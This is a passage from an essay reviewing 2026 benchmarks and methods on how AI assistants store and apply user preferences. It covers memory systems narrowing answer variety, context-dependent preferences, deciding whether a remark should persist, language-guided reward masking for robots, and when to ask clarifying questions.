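A remark in a conversation comes with its surroundings, and a note usually keeps only the conclusion. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, provide some evidence on whether this matters. They extracted preferences from 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and wrote a new question for each, in the same general category but a different situation. Each question had many reasonable answers. They sampled ten answers from each of six models, grouped the ones that would be equally useful to the user, and measured the variety by entropy:

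H = −Σ_j p_j · log₂ p_j

Here H stands for entropy, not the horizon, and p_j is the share of the ten answers in group j. Ten equivalent answers give an entropy of 0, and two groups of five give 1.

| What the model could see | Average change in entropy, compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| The full history of conversations | +2% |
| Past conversations retrieved for the question | −23% |
| MemoryOS | −22% |
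| MemoryBank | −40% |
| A-Mem | −40% |
| mem0 | −47% |

The last four are systems that build their own memory from the history. With memory, about a third of the questions got ten equivalent answers, compared with about 6% without it. The full history barely narrowed the answers, perhaps because the preference was surrounded by unrelated conversations. Retrieving the original conversations narrowed them by 23%, so making a remark more prominent has an effect even when its context is included. Three of the four memory systems narrowed the answers much further, but MemoryOS didn't. The results for those three fit the idea that notes leave out the limits of what the user said. *OP-Bench* (2026) similarly found, with older models, that elaborate memory systems tended to over-personalize more than simple retrieval.

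Less variety isn't necessarily a mistake, because a user may want the same taste to guide her choices in a new situation. Tan and colleagues also kept only clear, stable preferences. They discarded conversations mostly about tasks such as translation or summarizing, because such requests tend to be temporary. The benchmark was therefore unlikely to include speakers with a short horizon.

### The same preference in two situations

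*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models notice when a lasting preference doesn't fit the situation. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the wording of the request fixed and changes only the situation. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. She has plenty of credit on her wristband in one version, and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

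The eight models either picked one of four replies or wrote their own answer. These are the results for four of them.

| Model | Picks a suitable reply in both situations | Writes a suitable answer in both | Uses the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

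When Claude Opus 5 chose from the four replies, it recommended the ordinary coffee to the user with little credit. When it wrote its own reply, it told her to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues suggest that seeing a reply that sets the preference aside makes that option easier to consider.

The scores for written answers are probably somewhat harsh. Another language model judged the answers, and it counted even implicit reliance on the preference as a failure where the preference didn't fit. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that covered both cases without choosing, though "the pour-over if you have the credit, otherwise the urn" might be a sensible thing to tell a customer. But strict scoring can't explain why the models did so much better when they only had to pick a reply.

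Filtering notes by topic doesn't solve this problem. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference as usable in both situations for 99.4% of the pairs, because coffee is relevant to a question about coffee either way. A prompt that distinguished between whether a preference is true and whether it applies helped somewhat, raising GPT-6 Astra's rate of suitable written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%.

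A similar prompt worked much better in an earlier test with clearer social rules. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models memories that included a preference for jokes, emojis or a nickname such as "Rambo", then had them write formal messages to people like bank officers and tax agents. Each memory also included preferences that suited some of the messages.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the prompt | Suitable preferences applied | With the prompt |
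|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

These models are no longer the newest, and Yoon and colleagues rightly conclude that the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. But it removed most of Gemini's errors with little downside, so the model could evidently recognize an unsuitable joke and just didn't check for one by default. The coffee example is harder because the model has to work out for itself what a small balance rules out. Reasoning didn't help without the prompt, because it made models apply more preferences of both kinds. When one Qwen model was given the prompt, though, its reasoning version became more selective than its ordinary version.

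### Was the remark meant to last?

Some systems directly predict whether a remark has a long horizon. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) uses fixed rules and a small classifier to make this a yes-or-no decision. It adds "Keep all future answers under 200 words" to a permanent set of instructions, but not "Summarize this article in 200 words". This separates a horizon of one from an unlimited horizon, but it depends on words like "all future" and "this", which a phrase like "the cheapest" doesn't contain.

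*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tests how models make the same decision. The model sees a remark, a possible note about it, and a later task. It can save the note, use it only for the current task, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. It should save "I always prefer dark mode", but it shouldn't apply "Use APA for this report" to an unrelated report. If "Make it like last time" could refer to several earlier documents, the model should ask which one the user means.

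Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly on 81% of the 70 test items with no guidance beyond the definitions, but someone who knew only which of seven categories each item belonged to could get 80%. When the models had to call a tool instead of naming an action, Sonnet's accuracy fell to 53%. Gemma4-E4B, a small model, tried to save a note in 41 of the 70 cases and never asked the user anything. The prompts also differed between the two versions, so the tools may not be the only cause of the drop.

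Li and colleagues added 36 items based on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Human judges decided that 21 of the remarks applied only to the present task and seven should be saved. None of the small models tested on these items beat the 58% accuracy they would have got by treating every remark as temporary. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an assistant shouldn't assume by default that remarks are meant to last. The real remarks were also harder to judge. Two people working separately agreed on 74% of the real items they both considered usable, compared with 94% of the invented ones.

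Notes can also include limits on a preference. The instructions for *MAESTRO* (2026), a film-booking assistant, require it to keep any condition attached to a preference. *HabitusMem* (2026) records where a preference applies and whether it still holds. It keeps withdrawn preferences but marks them as withdrawn, so that the assistant can recognize and avoid them when they reappear in different wording. These records can preserve a limit that the user stated or that later events revealed. In *CUPID*'s simulated conversations, the user's first message always names the person, place or tool that her preference depends on, but a traveller who says "the cheapest" may give the assistant no limit to record.

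These tests vary the later situation, the wording or the kind of memory, but none varies the speaker's horizon while keeping her words the same. A model could therefore do well on all of them by relying on what people usually mean, without taking into account how many choices this speaker had in mind. A test of the horizon could have two users ask an assistant for "the cheapest", one with a single trip to book and the other handing over a year of travel, and compare the notes the assistant writes for each.

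### Choosing which features a robot should notice

A robot that follows spoken commands has to determine which features of a scene a command covers. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), a language model selects the features that matter for the stated goal, and the robot acts on those, so it doesn't have to learn about everything in view. This works less well when a person doesn't mention everything she cares about. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) tries to address this with a method that looks at how her behaviour changes between two situations, uses a language model to infer what hidden preference could explain the change, and then selects the features.

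*Masked IRL* trains a robot arm to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot's input is 19 numbers that describe positions and rotations. For each command and demonstration, GPT-4o produces a *mask* that marks every number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the command "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. If the command is just "stay away", GPT-5 first compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes what the speaker wanted the robot to avoid.

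The reward model then learns from two terms:

J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_IRL measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations. To compute L_mask, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalizes any change in the reward. The reward model is a neural network, but the effect is easier to see in a weighted sum, where noise of size ε in a feature with weight w_k changes the reward by |w_k| · ε. Since ε is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average penalty is |w_k|/2, so training pushes the weight towards zero unless it improves the fit to the demonstrations enough to offset the penalty.

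In the flight example, a mask based only on the words "the cheapest" marks stops as irrelevant. Because all three flights were nonstop, the user's choice gave no evidence about stops, so the penalty sets their weight to zero, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would have left it undetermined. With the mask, the lack of evidence therefore leads to the complete-reward reading, and if the request stays in force, the agent will later book the $200 flight with two stops. Peng and colleagues avoid this particular error by exchanging unmentioned features.

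The risk is smaller for the robot because its reward depends on the command, so a new command brings a new set of weights, and because the language model can keep an unmentioned feature if it predicts that people will care about it. This table shows how accurate the masks were for three kinds of command. Precision is the share of kept features that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that the mask kept.

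| Command | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Low recall is more harmful to later choices than low precision, because a missing feature can make the robot ignore something the person cares about, while an extra one means that it needs more demonstrations. Clarifying the command removed many of the extra features but didn't restore the missing ones. This is a good reason to use a penalty instead of deleting features outright, which did badly with GPT-4o's imperfect masks. On a real robot, the penalty reduced average regret by 44.8% compared with a method that used the command without a mask.

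The experiments didn't test a feature that is irrelevant now but matters later. The simulated people wanted, avoided or ignored each of five things, such as being close to the laptop, and anything they ignored had zero weight in every scene. The mask depends on the command and the scene, but not on how long the person expects the command to hold. As with the memory systems, the scope is inferred from the words and from what people usually want.

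### Asking how far a remark applies

An assistant could ask, "Just for this trip, or from now on?" Suppose it will make N more bookings, and let q be the probability that the user meant only this one. Wrongly saving her remark costs L points per later booking, and wrongly forgetting it costs G. If she can answer accurately, the question is worth asking when its cost c satisfies

c < N · min(q · L, (1 − q) · G)

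The right-hand side is the assistant's expected loss if it makes its best guess. With q = 0.6, L = 1 and G = 0.5, forgetting is the better guess and loses 0.2 points per booking on average. The question is then worth up to 0.2 points if one booking remains and up to 2 points if ten remain. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to find out how much a question really burdens a user. Li and colleagues mention this burden but don't measure it. Their scoring assumes that a wrong permanent note is worse than an unnecessary question, which seems reasonable as long as questions are rare. Yoon and colleagues add that asking people to confirm their preferences suits automated agents badly, since people expect those agents to work without their involvement.

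Models may also fail to ask when they should. Only 12 of Li and colleagues' 70 main test items called for a question, so the figures are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked in six of the 12 without guidance and in eight with written rules, while Qwen3.5-9B asked in none without guidance and in one with the rules.

*MAESTRO* uses an easier step between acting and asking. If a user's preference points to a best option that she hasn't explicitly chosen, the assistant suggests it and waits for her to confirm. A preference about how to compare options lets the assistant sort them but not select the top one. A flight agent with this rule would list the $200 flight first, and the user could see its two stops before the agent bought it. Confirming takes her a moment at every booking, but she doesn't have to predict what she will want.

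A question about scope is hard to answer because it asks the user to predict. The user who chose among three nonstop flights might sincerely reply, "Yes, always get me the cheapest", because she still isn't thinking about stops. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), a web agent instead looks for missing preferences that would help with future tasks, even when it can already complete the current one. Its instructions prioritize limits that determine whether an option is possible at all in recurring situations, and say that a stable preference may still be useless. Because the agent is planning for its own later choices, it doesn't need to know the user's horizon. It could ask her, "Would you take two stops to save $150?" If she says no, it can book the $350 nonstop.
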